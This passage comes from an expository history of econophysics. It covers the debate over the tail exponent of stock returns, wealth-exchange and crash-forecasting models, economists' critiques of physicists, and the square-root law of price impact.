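where r_t is today's return, ε_t is a normal random number and σ_t is today's volatility. A large move today raises tomorrow's volatility. Although the shocks are normal, the returns have a power-law tail whose exponent depends on b. At b = 1 the exponent is 2, at about 0.73 it is 3, and at about 0.58 it is 4. Groenendijk and colleagues (1995), in *A note on the relationship between GARCH and symmetric stable processes*, describe how this separates the two families of models. Engle's type can give any exponent from 2 upwards, while stable laws other than the normal one always have an exponent below 2.

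That suggested a more direct test, which was to estimate the exponent from the largest returns alone. A curve fitted to all the data mostly reflects small, everyday moves, because there are so many of them. In 1975 the statistician Bruce Hill had published an estimator for tails, the same maximum-likelihood formula that Clauset and colleagues later recommended. Koedijk, Schafgans and de Vries (1990), in *The Tail Index of Exchange Rate Returns*, applied extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, to exchange rates.

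Jansen and de Vries (1991), in *On the frequency of large stock returns*, did the same for American shares and concluded that the variance was finite. Meerschaert and Scheffler report that Jansen and de Vries's exponents were between 3 and 5. The 1991 study had appeared as a working paper in 1989, nine years before the Boston group's result.

The German economist Thomas Lux tested whether returns on the 30 shares in Germany's DAX index followed stable laws. *The stable Paretian hypothesis and the frequency of large returns* (1996), a version of the study published in a Hungarian journal, covers daily returns from 1988 to 1994. Standard tests of fit on the whole distribution gave stable laws some support, but Lux rejected them for every share when he applied Hill's estimator to the tails. The choice of method thus explains much of the 30-year disagreement over stable laws.

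Economists had also begun to use high-frequency data. Daníelsson and de Vries (1997) used them to estimate the tails of currency returns in *Tail index and quantile estimation with very high frequency data*. Jondeau and Rockinger (2003) called applications of extreme value theory to stock returns "abundant", though most of the studies they list used daily data.

### The physicists' estimates

Physicists began with stable laws too. Mantegna's 1991 study of the Milan exchange supported them. In a 1995 paper in *Nature*, he and Stanley analysed more than a million records of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from 1984 to 1989. They looked at how the peak height of the distribution of index changes varied with the length of the time interval.

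When n returns that follow a stable law are added, the width of the distribution grows as n^(1/α), so its peak falls as n^(−1/α). The measured peak fell with a slope of about −0.71 on logarithmic axes, which gives an α of about 1.4. The extreme tails were thinner than a stable law with that α allows. Mantegna and Stanley therefore proposed a truncated stable law, which follows a stable law in the middle and falls off exponentially in the tails. Its variance is finite, so the distribution of summed returns eventually approaches a normal curve, but very slowly.

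Three years later Stanley's group abandoned the exponential tail. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues calculated five-minute returns from every trade in the 1,000 largest American companies during 1994 and 1995. They divided each of the 40 million returns by its company's standard deviation so that they could pool them. From 2 to 100 standard deviations, the tail exponent was 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses.

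They obtained the first figure by fitting a line to a cumulative curve and put its error at 0.03, but the stated errors of such fits are unreliable. A second method, based on Hill's, gave 2.84 for the same gains, so the true uncertainty was several times larger.

Two longer papers followed in 1999. In *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues extended the S&P 500 series to 1996 and added the Tokyo and Hong Kong indices, whose daily returns had exponents of 3.05 and 3.03. They also explained why older estimates were smaller. When they fitted only S&P 500 moves between half a standard deviation and three standard deviations, they got an exponent of 1.6 or 1.7, close to Mandelbrot's value for cotton. Mandelbrot had only about 2,000 observations, too few to measure the far tail.

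Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, in *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies*, added 35 million daily records for about 16,000 American companies from 1962 to 1996. The tail exponent stayed near 3 for periods from five minutes to about 16 days. Over longer periods, the distribution of gains slowly moved closer to a normal distribution, and at about four years its exponent was above 5 by either method. The exponent for losses hardly changed and was still around 3.5.

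This persistence was odd, since returns with an exponent of 3 should lose their fat tails when added up. The group generated independent random numbers with that exponent, and sums of 256 of them were indistinguishable from a normal curve. Sums of one-minute S&P 500 returns began to converge only after about four trading days (1,560 minutes). When the physicists shuffled the real returns, the sums converged quickly. The slow convergence therefore came from the order of the returns, and volatility clustering is the likely reason.

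The tail exponent of an index was about 3, like that of single shares, even though averaging many shares should bring its returns closer to normal. In a second shuffle, the group scrambled each company's returns separately and built an artificial index from them. The distribution of its returns approached a normal curve as they added companies, so the real index's fat tail comes from shares moving together.

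### What was new

Lux (2008), in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics*, is the bluntest about who came first. He writes that econophysics had "repeated the thirty-year development in economics within a shorter time interval", from stable laws to their rejection. Lux has a stake because his own 1996 paper is among those that preceded the physicists' work, but the dates support him. Economists had already established that the variance was finite, estimated exponents between 3 and 5, and had models with power-law tails.

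Economists were also the first to show that volatility stays correlated with its past values for a very long time. Zhuanxin Ding, Granger and Engle did so in 1993, and Lux notes that two groups of physicists found the same thing independently in 1997.

The 1998 paper listed three earlier proposals, the normal curve, the stable law and the truncated stable law, and presented its result as different from all three. It did not mention Student's t, Jansen and de Vries, or Lux, but it cited Hill and a 1996 survey by the econometrician Adrian Pagan, who had himself examined the tails of returns. In 1999 Plerou and colleagues, from the same group, credited "earlier independent studies" by Lux and others with similar results.

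The physicists were the first to follow the tail of share returns out to 100 standard deviations, and to compare so many companies over periods from minutes to years. They used shuffling experiments to separate the effect of time from the effect of companies moving together. They also showed that good researchers had disagreed because the middle and the tail of the same data give different exponents.

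The most ambitious claim of Stanley's group was that the exponent is the same in every market. Economists had estimated it separately for each one. The group suspected a universal constant, and Plerou and colleagues compared the correlations between companies to those of a physical system at its critical point. The shuffling results don't require a critical point, because news about interest rates or the economy also makes share prices move together. Engle's model gives an exponent of 3 for one value of b without any interaction between traders, though its memory of past volatility fades too fast to match real markets. In 2003 Gabaix and the Boston physicists proposed another mechanism, based on the trades of very large investors.

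### The crash of October 1987

The exponent matters most for estimating the risk of crashes. On 19 October 1987 the American market fell by about 22%, when the standard deviation of daily returns was typically about 1%. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a fall of more than 20 standard deviations on any given day is less than one in 10^88.

Suppose instead that a market falls by more than 3% about once a year. A fall of more than 21% is seven times as large, so with an exponent of 3 it is 7³ = 343 times rarer and should happen about once in 343 years. With an exponent of 1.7 it should happen about once in 27 years. These calculations treat every day as equally risky, but extreme moves are much more likely when volatility is high. The market had already fallen by about 5% on the trading day before the crash, which weakens the objection that the crash came rather soon for an exponent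 of 3.

Novak and Beirlant (2006), in *The magnitude of a market crash can be predicted*, asked whether data available on the eve of a crash could have indicated its size. They argue that extreme value theory can help to answer this and similar questions, such as how far a market might fall once in 40 years. The theory does not predict when such a fall will happen.

### Had economists neglected Mandelbrot?

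Some physicists defend their work as reviving an insight that economists had refused to face. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, calls econophysics the continuation of "Mandelbrot's heresy". He credits it with putting data first, unlike theories that start from rational behaviour, and grants that the tails of real returns are "not Lévy-stable".

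The charge of neglect is wrong about empirical research in finance. Fama's thesis confirmed Mandelbrot's main finding within two years. Blume, Teichmoeller, Officer, and Blattberg and Gonedes tested stable laws, and Lux describes thirty years of argument for and against them. Varga (1999) surveyed these studies in *Stock Return Distributions* and concluded against the stable law. Economists rejected it mainly because monthly returns looked too close to normally distributed, which is the kind of evidence physicists say should decide such matters. Engle shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics for his model of changing volatility.

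The charge is fairer when aimed at financial theory. The Black-Scholes formula of 1973 assumes normal returns, and Gopikrishnan and colleagues were right that theorists kept the assumption because it simplified their calculations. Cootner and Granger's early objection was also partly about convenience. The physicists could reasonably say that the simplest theory still left out the fat tails that financial statisticians had known about for decades. But economists hadn't overlooked the problem, and by the 1990s many were working on option prices with changing volatility.

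### Where the exponent stands

A few researchers still argue that returns have infinite variance. Hill's estimator can overestimate the tail exponent in samples of ordinary size, so data from a stable law with an exponent just below 2 may give an estimate near 3. *Distributional Analysis of the Stocks Comprising the DAX 30* reports that neither Hill's estimator nor a direct fit could reject stable laws for German shares. After earlier studies of German shares had disagreed, Lux (2000) applied improved estimators in *On moment condition failure in German stock returns* and found that the tails were too thin for infinite variance in the vast majority of cases. The bias in Hill's estimator also doesn't explain why returns become closer to normally distributed over longer periods, which would not happen under a stable law with infinite variance.

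A more serious dispute is whether the tail is a power law at all. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2005), in *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, compare the power law with the stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law but can look like one over a wide range. The two are hard to tell apart, as in many of the data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined.

The exponent also varies more than the word "law" suggests. Watorek and colleagues studied contracts tracking share indices, individual shares, commodities, currencies and cryptocurrencies from 2017 to 2020. For returns over one second, the exponents for six major share indices ranged from 2.8 to 3.9. Large American shares had an exponent of 3.7 over one second and 5.0 over the longest period. Five major currencies stayed closest to the claimed value, averaging between 3.1 and 3.2 for periods up to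 a minute, but their average was 5.0 over an hour. These are least-squares fits, and the contracts may behave a little differently from the assets they track.

The same team had earlier proposed that markets were speeding up, so that fat tails would disappear over ever shorter periods. In data from 1998 and 1999, the exponent of 3 held only up to two hours for the 30 Dow shares and five minutes for the 30 DAX shares, compared with 16 days in Plerou's older records. This trend has not continued steadily in the newer data. Share prices begin to move together within minutes, much sooner than in the 1990s, and this keeps the tails of index returns fat.

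A short episode can strongly affect the estimate, as the pandemic shows. Watorek and colleagues added up the hourly returns of the 30 largest companies in each of four countries, then repeated the calculation without the data from 9 to 27 March 2020.

| Country | Exponent, 2018–2020 | Exponent without the three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Germany | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 4.7 |
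| France | 2.7 | 6.2 |

Removing three weeks from three years of data turned an apparent cubic law into something much closer to a normal curve. Any account of risk should include extreme periods, but an exponent that depends so heavily on one of them is a poor candidate for a physical constant. Watorek and colleagues conclude that the exponent of 3 is common enough to serve as a reference but "cannot be called 'a law'".

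Researchers still use the cubic law as a target that simulated markets should reproduce, as *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) does. The paper lists rival explanations for the law, including the sizes of large investors and herding by traders who follow price changes, and finds no earlier work that measures how much each contributes or how they interact.

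## Wealth-exchange models, crash forecasts and the quarrel with economists

Other physicists tried to explain how money spreads through a population and to forecast when markets will crash. This work relied on physical theory far more than the cubic law did, and it drew sharper criticism, some of it from economists who had welcomed econophysics.

### Trading at random

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, treat money the way physicists treat energy. Ordinary people can hand money to one another but can't print it, so in a closed economy the total is fixed. The derivation of the exponential law for energy then carries over, with money in place of energy, and gives

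P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T),

where m is the money one agent holds and T, the "temperature", is the average per agent.

A three-person economy shows why fair trades lead to inequality. Everyone starts with $1. In each round, one randomly chosen person pays $1 to another randomly chosen person, or nothing if the payer has no money. There are ten ways to divide the three dollar bills. Each move from one division to another is as likely as the reverse move, so in the long run all ten are equally common. A given person has nothing in four of them, $1 in three, $2 in two and $3 in one. The equal split they started with occurs only a tenth of the time.

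With many people, these falling steps become an exponential curve. If the average is $1,000, the share of people with more than m dollars is e^(−m/1000). About 37% of people have more than the average, 5% have more than $3,000, and half have less than $693. The richest tenth hold a third of the money.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko simulated trades of a fixed amount, trades of random amounts, and an economy with firms that borrow, hire and sell. All three settled into the same distribution of money. When they let agents borrow up to $800 each, the distribution kept its shape but its temperature rose from $1,000 to $1,800, so debt made balances more unequal. With unlimited debt, the distribution never settles.

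The result depends on each trade being as likely as its reverse. Suppose the loser pays a third of his money. Someone with $900 who loses to someone with $300 pays $300, and both end up with $600. If the second person then loses, he pays $200, and they have $800 and $400 instead of the original amounts. Under this rule few people are nearly broke, and the curve has a hump, although its upper end still falls exponentially.

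### Angle's earlier model

The sociologist John Angle had published a model built on this second rule in *Social Forces* in 1986. He was formalising an anthropological theory that inequality begins when people produce more than they need to survive and compete for the surplus. In his first version the richer party had better odds of winning, but he later made the odds equal. Three physicists, Slava Ispolatov, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner, introduced an equivalent model in 1998 without knowing of Angle's. The economist Thomas Lux told econophysicists about Angle at a conference in Kolkata in 2005. Lux writes in *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models* that they had "reinvented" Angle's process.

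The exponential version also had forerunners. According to Yakovenko and Rosser's *Colloquium* (2009), Eleonora Bennati had published similar ideas in little-known Italian journals in 1988 and 1993. Mandelbrot noticed the analogy between trades and colliding molecules in 1960, but dropped it because it did not give Pareto's power law.

Physicists gave Angle credit once they knew about him. Yakovenko and Rosser call him the pioneer of the approach, and *Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of money/energy exchange models* (2023) lists his 1986 article first among its references. But the connection came nineteen years after Angle's paper, from an economist who read both literatures. Yakovenko and Rosser have a better claim to novelty relative to economics. Economists had usually modelled each person's income as a separate random process, and only a few who studied why people use money had looked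 at trades between pairs of people.

### The fit to income data

Testing the model directly would require data on how much money people hold. Yakovenko and Rosser suggested bank balances, but no one had been able to get them, so physicists used wealth and income data instead. In American tax returns for 1997, incomes below roughly $120,000, which covered about 97% of the population, fitted an exponential curve. The top 3% followed a power law. From 1983 to 2000 the exponential part kept its shape, apart from growth in average income, while the power law's exponent fell from 1.8 to 1.4 and the top group's excess share of all income rose from 4% to 20%.

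The fit is impressive for a curve with one adjustable number, but it does not test the exchange model. People do not trade parts of their salaries. Yakovenko and Rosser recognise this and model income differently. For the rich, they assume changes proportional to income, which gives a power law. For everyone else, they assume random dollar changes that do not depend on the level of income, which gives the exponential. Because both this process and random exchange can produce an exponential curve, the tax data can't show that exchange is responsible.

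They also note evidence that fits poorly with a law based on randomness alone. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Their theory gives 0.375 for families with two earners, close to the American figure from 1947 to 1994 and to the average for rich Western countries. But the Nordic countries have coefficients in the mid-0.20s, and many Latin American countries exceed 0.50. Yakovenko and Rosser attribute these differences to history and politics, which their model leaves out. *Exponential Structure of Income Inequality* (2016) nevertheless extends the exponential claim to 67 countries.

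Economists have since examined both assumptions about income. In 2016 Gabaix, Benjamin Moll and two mathematicians showed that standard models of proportional growth respond much too slowly to explain how fast top incomes rose in the United States. In 2021 Fatih Guvenen and colleagues found, using earnings records of millions of American workers, that in a typical year most people's pay barely changes while a few people's changes enormously, and that the pattern varies with age and income. A steady stream of small random changes would not produce this pattern.

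Researchers have also applied exchange models to wealth. In the "yard-sale" model, two people bet a share of the poorer one's wealth. Someone who wins 20% and then loses 20% has 96% of what they started with, so the poor tend to get poorer even though every bet is fair, and eventually one person owns almost everything. Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, and colleagues added redistribution, an advantage for the rich and the possibility of debt. In 2019 they reported that the extended model matched American wealth surveys to within a fraction of 1%. It has three adjustable parameters, and, as with income, a close fit does not show what mechanism produces the distribution.

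### Dating a crash

In 1996 Sornette, Anders Johansen and Bouchaud reported that the S&P 500 had oscillated in a distinctive way before the crash of October 1987, as did James Feigenbaum and Peter Freund independently. Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette then built a model of crashes, published in 2000. Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall defended the model on philosophical grounds in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017).

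The model assumes that traders in a bubble know it may burst and demand compensation for the risk. Suppose that on a given day there is a 0.5% chance of a 20% crash. The price must then rise by 0.1% on each day without a crash to make the shares worth holding. As the danger grows, the price climbs faster. Traders also imitate one another, like the atoms of a magnet lining up, so the danger grows as a power of the time left before a critical date. Adding up the daily rises gives the main part of the formula:

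ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]

- t_c is the critical date, when a crash is most likely.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the market would reach on that date.
- B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price starts below its final level and climbs towards it ever more steeply.
- The cosine adds an oscillation that speeds up as the date approaches. Each cycle is shorter than the last by the same factor, e^(2π/ω). Sornette's group usually found ω near 6.4, which makes the factor about 2.7. Peaks might then come a year, four and a half months and seven weeks before the critical date.
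- C sets the size of the oscillation, and φ shifts its peaks.

The name "log-periodic" refers to the cosine, which is periodic in the logarithm of the time remaining. The theory explains this oscillation by assuming that traders influence one another through a hierarchy of groups. The oscillation matters for forecasting because several shortening cycles indicate a date much more precisely than a smooth curve does.

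The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and it has done poorly in tests on past crashes. In 2001 Feigenbaum, one of its discoverers, found that the oscillation before the 1987 crash was not statistically significant if he left out the last year of data. Bouchaud had already co-written a 1999 paper disputing claims to have predicted the market fall of October 1997. In 2013 David Brée and Nathan Joseph fitted the formula to the run-up to 11 crashes in Hong Kong, and only seven of the fits gave values in the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified. Brée and two other colleagues showed that dating a crash with the formula is hard because quite different critical dates fit the same prices almost equally well.

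Forecasts made in advance have a mixed record. In January 1999 Johansen and Sornette predicted that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by about 50% within the year, and it rose by 37%. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would rally briefly and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead gained about 26% in 2003. In July 2009 Sornette's group gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely period for the Shanghai market to turn. It peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value that month.

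The successes are interesting, but judging the method requires a full list of forecasts and a comparison with simpler rules. Sornette's group began to address this in November 2009 by depositing encrypted forecasts and revealing them six months later, so that no one could alter them or drop the failures. The first round covered only four assets, too few to estimate a success rate.

The model also allows a bubble to end without a crash, so a missed date doesn't refute it. Min Shu and colleagues even applied it to the crash of March 2020, concluding that the market's own instability had caused the fall and the pandemic had only triggered it. A crash with such an obvious outside cause could reasonably have been treated as an exception. Jhun and colleagues concede that crashes do not form a universality class in the strict physical sense, and they call the model only "possibly" predictive. They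 value it mainly for showing how imitation could produce a crash from inside the market. That claim is sensible, but it does not depend on the oscillation.

### What the critics praised

In 2006 four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, published "Worrying Trends in Econophysics" in *Physica A*. They were unorthodox economists themselves. Ormerod had written *The Death of Economics* and Keen *Debunking Economics*, and members of the group had published in physics journals. They credited econophysicists with confirming fat tails and showing that the growth rates of large firms vary less than those of small ones, although economists had anticipated both. They gave their highest praise to a finding about correlations between share prices.

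An investor who wants to spread risk needs to know which shares move together. Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 takes these correlations as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. With 400 shares there are 79,800 pairs. Mathematically, a table of correlations breaks down into separate patterns of joint movement, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. If no shares were related and the data were unlimited, every eigenvalue would be 1. With N unrelated shares and only T days of data, chance alone spreads them between

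(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))².

For 400 shares and 1,600 days, this range runs from 0.25 to 2.25, and an eigenvalue inside it could be pure noise. In 1999 Laurent Laloux, Bouchaud and two colleagues examined 406 shares from the S&P 500 and found that about 94% of the eigenvalues fell within the noise range. The largest, which represents the whole market moving together, was about 25 times the upper limit. Stanley's group published a similar result in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters*.

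The four economists thought this undermined portfolio theory, but it undermines only the use of raw estimated correlations, since the theory assumes the true ones. Although finance researchers had complained about noisy estimates since about 1980, the physicists supplied a boundary between noise and information. Researchers from several fields then took up the problem. Ledoit, who had worked on the crash model, and the statistician Michael Wolf published a popular remedy in 2004 that pulls extreme estimates towards a simple pattern. A 2017 review by Joël Bun, Bouchaud and Marc Potters treated that remedy and the physicists' methods as parts of one theory.

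### Four complaints and the replies

The critics' first complaint was that econophysicists did not know the work economists had already done. The fullest reply was *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, by McCauley, a physicist at the University of Houston. He thought it safer to ignore the lessons of economics textbooks than to take them seriously, and he wanted physicists to read economists mainly to avoid repeating their mistakes. This leaves much of the complaint unanswered, because the neglected work included Angle's model and thirty years of statistical studies of returns, none of which depends on the textbook theory he rejected.

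McCauley also denied that Herbert Simon had anticipated any quantitative result in econophysics. He is right about share prices, but Simon's 1955 paper derived power laws from proportional growth and applied them to incomes and city sizes.

The critics' second complaint was that the statistics were weak, since log-normal data can easily pass for a power law. McCauley called this an old wives' tale and said careful analysts avoid the mistake. He argued that econometricians choose a model first and force the data to fit, whereas his group starts from the histogram. But a year later Clauset and colleagues showed how often researchers had accepted doubtful power laws. McCauley's best argument, that many models can fit the same finite data, also favours the critics, since analysts then need formal comparisons between rival models.

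McCauley mostly agreed with the third complaint, about the belief in universal regularities. He saw no reason to expect universality in social behaviour, and said that exponents differ from market to market. He also agreed with the critics' complaint that enthusiasts had stretched log-periodic forecasting into "doomsday speculations" before anyone had tested it rigorously on markets. One paper had extended the method to world population and found a singularity around 2050. McCauley thought that the basic idea deserved a test but that the model had too many free parameters to be falsifiable.

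The critics' last complaint was that physicists' models conserve income, although production creates it. They allowed that conservation might roughly describe hunter-gatherers. McCauley called even the conservation of money "a silly assumption" in an age when banks create money by extending credit. He added that most leading groups, including those in Boston and Fribourg, had never made that assumption.

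Yakovenko and Rosser defend the assumption that money is conserved. When one person pays another, the sum of their balances does not change, and a loan creates a debt equal to the cash lent. They compare a central bank that adds money slowly to a stove heating a kettle, whose temperature rises but is well defined at every moment. *Applications of statistical mechanics to economics* (2012) extends this defence to routine central-bank operations but not to the Federal Reserve's huge purchases after 2008.

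The two sides were partly talking about different things. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had claimed only that money is conserved and had warned that wealth is not. Some other physicists' models do not conserve wealth. In 2000 Bouchaud and Marc Mézard published one in which investments grow at random and people also exchange wealth, and the wealth of the rich follows a power law. The complaint is stronger when someone uses the exchange model to explain income. Even the models with growth add wealth at a random rate, without accounting for what anyone produces. Angle, the sociologist whose priority the physicists had overlooked, took their side in a separate published reply with three of them.

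### The charges against economics

McCauley countered that standard economics had been falsified. He claimed that the physicist M. F. M. Osborne had refuted its supply and demand curves in 1977, and that no textbook model was even a first approximation to a real market. He proposed replacing courses in microeconomics and macroeconomics with mathematics, physics, programming and cell biology. This proposal is hard to take seriously, because students would learn methods for analysing an economy without learning how economies work.

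The financial crisis strengthened the physicists' case. In October 2008 Bouchaud called in *Nature* for a scientific revolution in economics. Roehner (2010), in *Fifteen years of econophysics*, summarises Bouchaud's main charge, that economics relies on axioms nobody has properly tested and that some economists think these concepts "supersede any empirical observation". Bouchaud (2009) adds in *The (Unfortunate) Complexity of the Economy* that if rational traders quickly correct every mistake, only an outside shock can cause a crisis, yet markets often move sharply without important news.

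Bouchaud illustrates the alternative with a model originally used for magnets. Each trader has a private opinion, hears the same public information and feels pressure to follow the majority. If the pressure is weak, the average opinion tracks the information smoothly. Above a threshold, optimism persists while conditions get worse, then suddenly collapses. No single "representative" trader behaves like this crowd. Bouchaud admits that such models aim to be "inspiring rather than convincing", but he finds them more realistic than agents with infinite foresight.

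Roehner, a physicist in Paris, explains economists' resistance less charitably. He says physicists could publish in their own journals, beyond the control of economics referees, did not accept the profession's axioms and were unimpressed by its mathematics. He recalls telling his host at Harvard in 1998 about Stanley's group, a few kilometres away, without attracting "the slightest attention". A member of the group gave a talk at Harvard days later, but none of the department's leading figures came.

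The anecdote shows indifference, which may have had more ordinary causes than ideology. Roehner's other evidence is weaker. He cites one letter to *Nature*, which makes a claim about past unemployment that he believes is false, and concludes that economists do not want an honest dialogue. He also suggests that free-market politics influenced the economics Nobel prizes, and counts Vernon Smith among the laureates who belonged to the Mont Pélerin Society. But Smith won for laboratory experiments, the kind of testing Roehner wants.

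Bouchaud's charge was fair to much of the macroeconomics of 2008, but less fair to economics as a whole. Daniel Hamermesh counted the articles in three leading economics journals and found that pure theory fell from more than half of them in 1983 to about a fifth in 2011. Macroeconomists have since built many models in which households differ in income and wealth, and some solve them with the Fokker-Planck equation, which Yakovenko and Rosser apply to income. Most of these models still assume that people optimise, so they answer the objection about representative agents better than the one about rationality. Roehner found the same fault in his own field, complaining that econophysicists had proposed a wide range of stock-market models that all reproduced the basic facts but made no testable predictions, so nobody could choose between them.

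### The minority game

In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, Shalizi endorses all four complaints but also criticises economists, whose theory of perfectly rational, self-interested people he calls false. Experiments contradict it, and no real creature could do the calculations it requires. He notes that classical physics is also false but remains an excellent approximation in the right conditions. He thinks economic theory works tolerably where decisions are simple, so physicists have no excuse for not learning it.

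His main example of what goes wrong is the minority game, which the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang derived from a puzzle by Brian Arthur about a bar in Santa Fe that is fun only when it isn't crowded. An odd number of players each choose 0 or 1, and those in the minority win. Players remember which side won in the last few rounds. With a memory of two rounds there are four possible histories, and a strategy gives a choice for each one. Each player has a few random strategies and uses whichever would have done best so far.

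Physicists analysed this game with the mathematics of disordered magnets and found a phase transition. If each player has two tables, the transition occurs when the number of possible histories is about a third of the number of players. Bouchaud considers the game a promising model of speculation. When there are few speculators, the market is predictable and they profit. As more join, the profits vanish and some leave. This keeps the market near the transition, where bursts of activity resemble those in real prices.

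Shalizi had this game in mind when he complained that physicists ignored the evidence on how people choose. Real people do not consult random tables. He is right that physicists seldom checked how people play, but the economists Giulio Bottazzi and Giovanna Devetag had groups of five play the game for money, and reported in 2003 and 2007 that the groups usually coordinated better than random choice would. That supports the general idea that people adapt to one another, but not the use of random tables to model their choices. Shalizi's objection does not undermine Bouchaud's argument about entry and exit, which assumes only that traders go where the profits are. The claim that prices near the threshold resemble real ones depends much more on how players decide.

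Shalizi also says that econophysicists' real achievements owed nothing to the distinctive ideas of physics. The work on correlations is a partial exception. The statistician John Wishart studied random matrices in 1928, but the physicist Eugene Wigner made them an important subject in the 1950s by using them to model the energy levels of heavy nuclei.

In 2016 Ormerod revisited the critique. He thought econophysics had added to scientific knowledge but still lacked influence with economists and policy makers, and that ignorance of the economic literature and weak statistics remained obstacles. He now also complained that physicists expected good science to win recognition by itself and ignored policy makers' incentives. He advised them to work on three problems on which he thought economists were giving policy makers poor answers: how people decide in an online society, how networks spread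 business cycles, and how to measure output in a digital economy.

The debate over exchange models has moved towards the critics' position. In 2023 Max Greenberg and Oliver Gao reviewed twenty-five years of this work and argued that it now needed to represent economic structure and processes more explicitly to explain more.

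## Price impact and market microstructure

Nobody could get the bank balances needed to test the exchange models, but detailed trading records were available. Electronic exchanges log every order, and some physicists worked for trading firms that kept their own records. Physicists used these data to study price impact, the average price change that an order of a given size causes. Economists already studied such questions in the field of market microstructure, which examines how orders and trading rules form prices.

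### Inside the order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept, and it stays in the book until someone trades against it or the owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best limit orders. Suppose the lowest offers are 300 shares at $10.01 and 500 at $10.02. A market order to buy 600 shares takes all 300 at $10.01 and another 300 at $10.02, which raises the best offer by one cent.

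The order book rarely holds enough orders to fill a large investor's trade at once. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) report in *The “double” square-root law* that, for the most liquid Tokyo shares, the orders waiting at the best price typically total only about 0.01% of a day's volume. A fund that wants to buy 1% of the day's volume therefore splits its purchase (the "metaorder") into smaller "child orders". Metaorders below about 1% of daily volume had around ten child orders on average, and larger ones had many more. A metaorder of 10% of daily volume typically took about 90 minutes. Traders also space out their child orders so that market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices to both buyers and sellers, are less likely to notice them and raise their prices.

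### Kyle's benchmark

Albert Kyle published the economists' standard model of price impact in *Econometrica* in 1985. An insider knows the true value v of a share. Everyone else expects it to be p₀, with a standard deviation of s_v. Other investors buy or sell a random total with standard deviation s_u, for reasons unrelated to value. The market maker sees only the combined order and sets the price at his best estimate of the value.

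Suppose he raises the price by λ for every share of net buying. An insider who buys x shares expects to earn x(v − p₀ − λx), which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. The market maker's estimate is consistent with this behaviour only if

λ = s_v / (2s_u).

Impact is therefore proportional to order size, and it is permanent because it reflects information. Economists call the slope "Kyle's lambda" and use it to measure how hard a share is to trade.

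In 2004 Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl gave another argument that price impact should be linear. Suppose that a purchase of n shares permanently raised the price by √n cents and a sale lowered it by as much. A trader could buy 100 shares one at a time, raising the price by 100 cents, then sell them all at once, lowering it by only 10. The trader would pay an average of about 50 cents a share above the starting price and sell at about 90 cents above it. Permanent impact has to be linear to rule out such profits. Nonlinear impact can rule them out only if it fades or depends on more than the size of each separate trade.

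### The square-root law

Measurements on large orders gave a different curve. The square-root law states that a metaorder of size Q moves the price on average by

I = Y σ √(Q/V),

where σ is the daily volatility, V the daily volume and Y a constant of order one. Take Y = 1 and a share with a daily volatility of 2%. A purchase of 1% of daily volume raises the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. A purchase of 4% raises it by 0.4%, so four times the size only doubles the impact. The time taken to complete the order does not appear in the formula.

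Practitioners had this rule before physicists adopted it. In 1983 Thomas Loeb of Wells Fargo Investment Advisors published estimates of the cost of trading blocks of shares, which rose less than proportionally with block size. In the 1990s BARRA, a Californian firm that sold risk models to fund managers, used a square root in its model of trading costs. Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn, who both worked there, explained it by the risk a dealer takes. After buying a block, the dealer needs a time proportional to Q/V to find other buyers. The price moves by about σ√(Q/V) in that time, and the dealer charges for that risk.

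In 2005 Robert Almgren and three colleagues rejected the familiar square-root rule. They analysed orders that Citigroup had executed for its clients and found that temporary impact grew as the 3/5 power of the trading rate. Permanent impact was roughly linear, as Kyle's theory and the argument about money machines require.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, list 14 estimates of the exponent from earlier work, which range from 0.4 to 0.7. Some of them are:

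| Orders | Period | Metaorders | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, US shares | 2001–2003 | 29,509 | 0.6 |
| Spanish exchange, various traders | 2001–2004 | 55,309 | 0.7 |
| London exchange, various traders | 2002–2004 | 90,393 | 0.5 |
| US institutions, shares | 2007–2009 | 6.9 million | 0.47 |
| Capital Fund Management, futures | 2007–2010 | 500,000 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Bitcoin, various traders | 2011–2013 | 1 million | 0.5 |
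| Capital Fund Management, options | 2013–2016 | 450,000 | 0.40–0.43 |

These differences in the exponent matter in practice, because quadrupling an order multiplies its impact by 1.7 if the exponent is 0.4 and by 2.6 if it is 0.7. Several of the data sets came from Capital Fund Management, the Paris trading firm that Bouchaud chairs. *The square-root impact law also holds for option markets* (2016) reported that the firm's trades moved implied volatility, the market's price for future fluctuations. The curve was again strongly concave, and the effect was about as large as in other markets. A group that included the physicists Doyne Farmer and Fabrizio Lillo thought that a logarithm fitted the 6.9 million American metaorders better than any power law.

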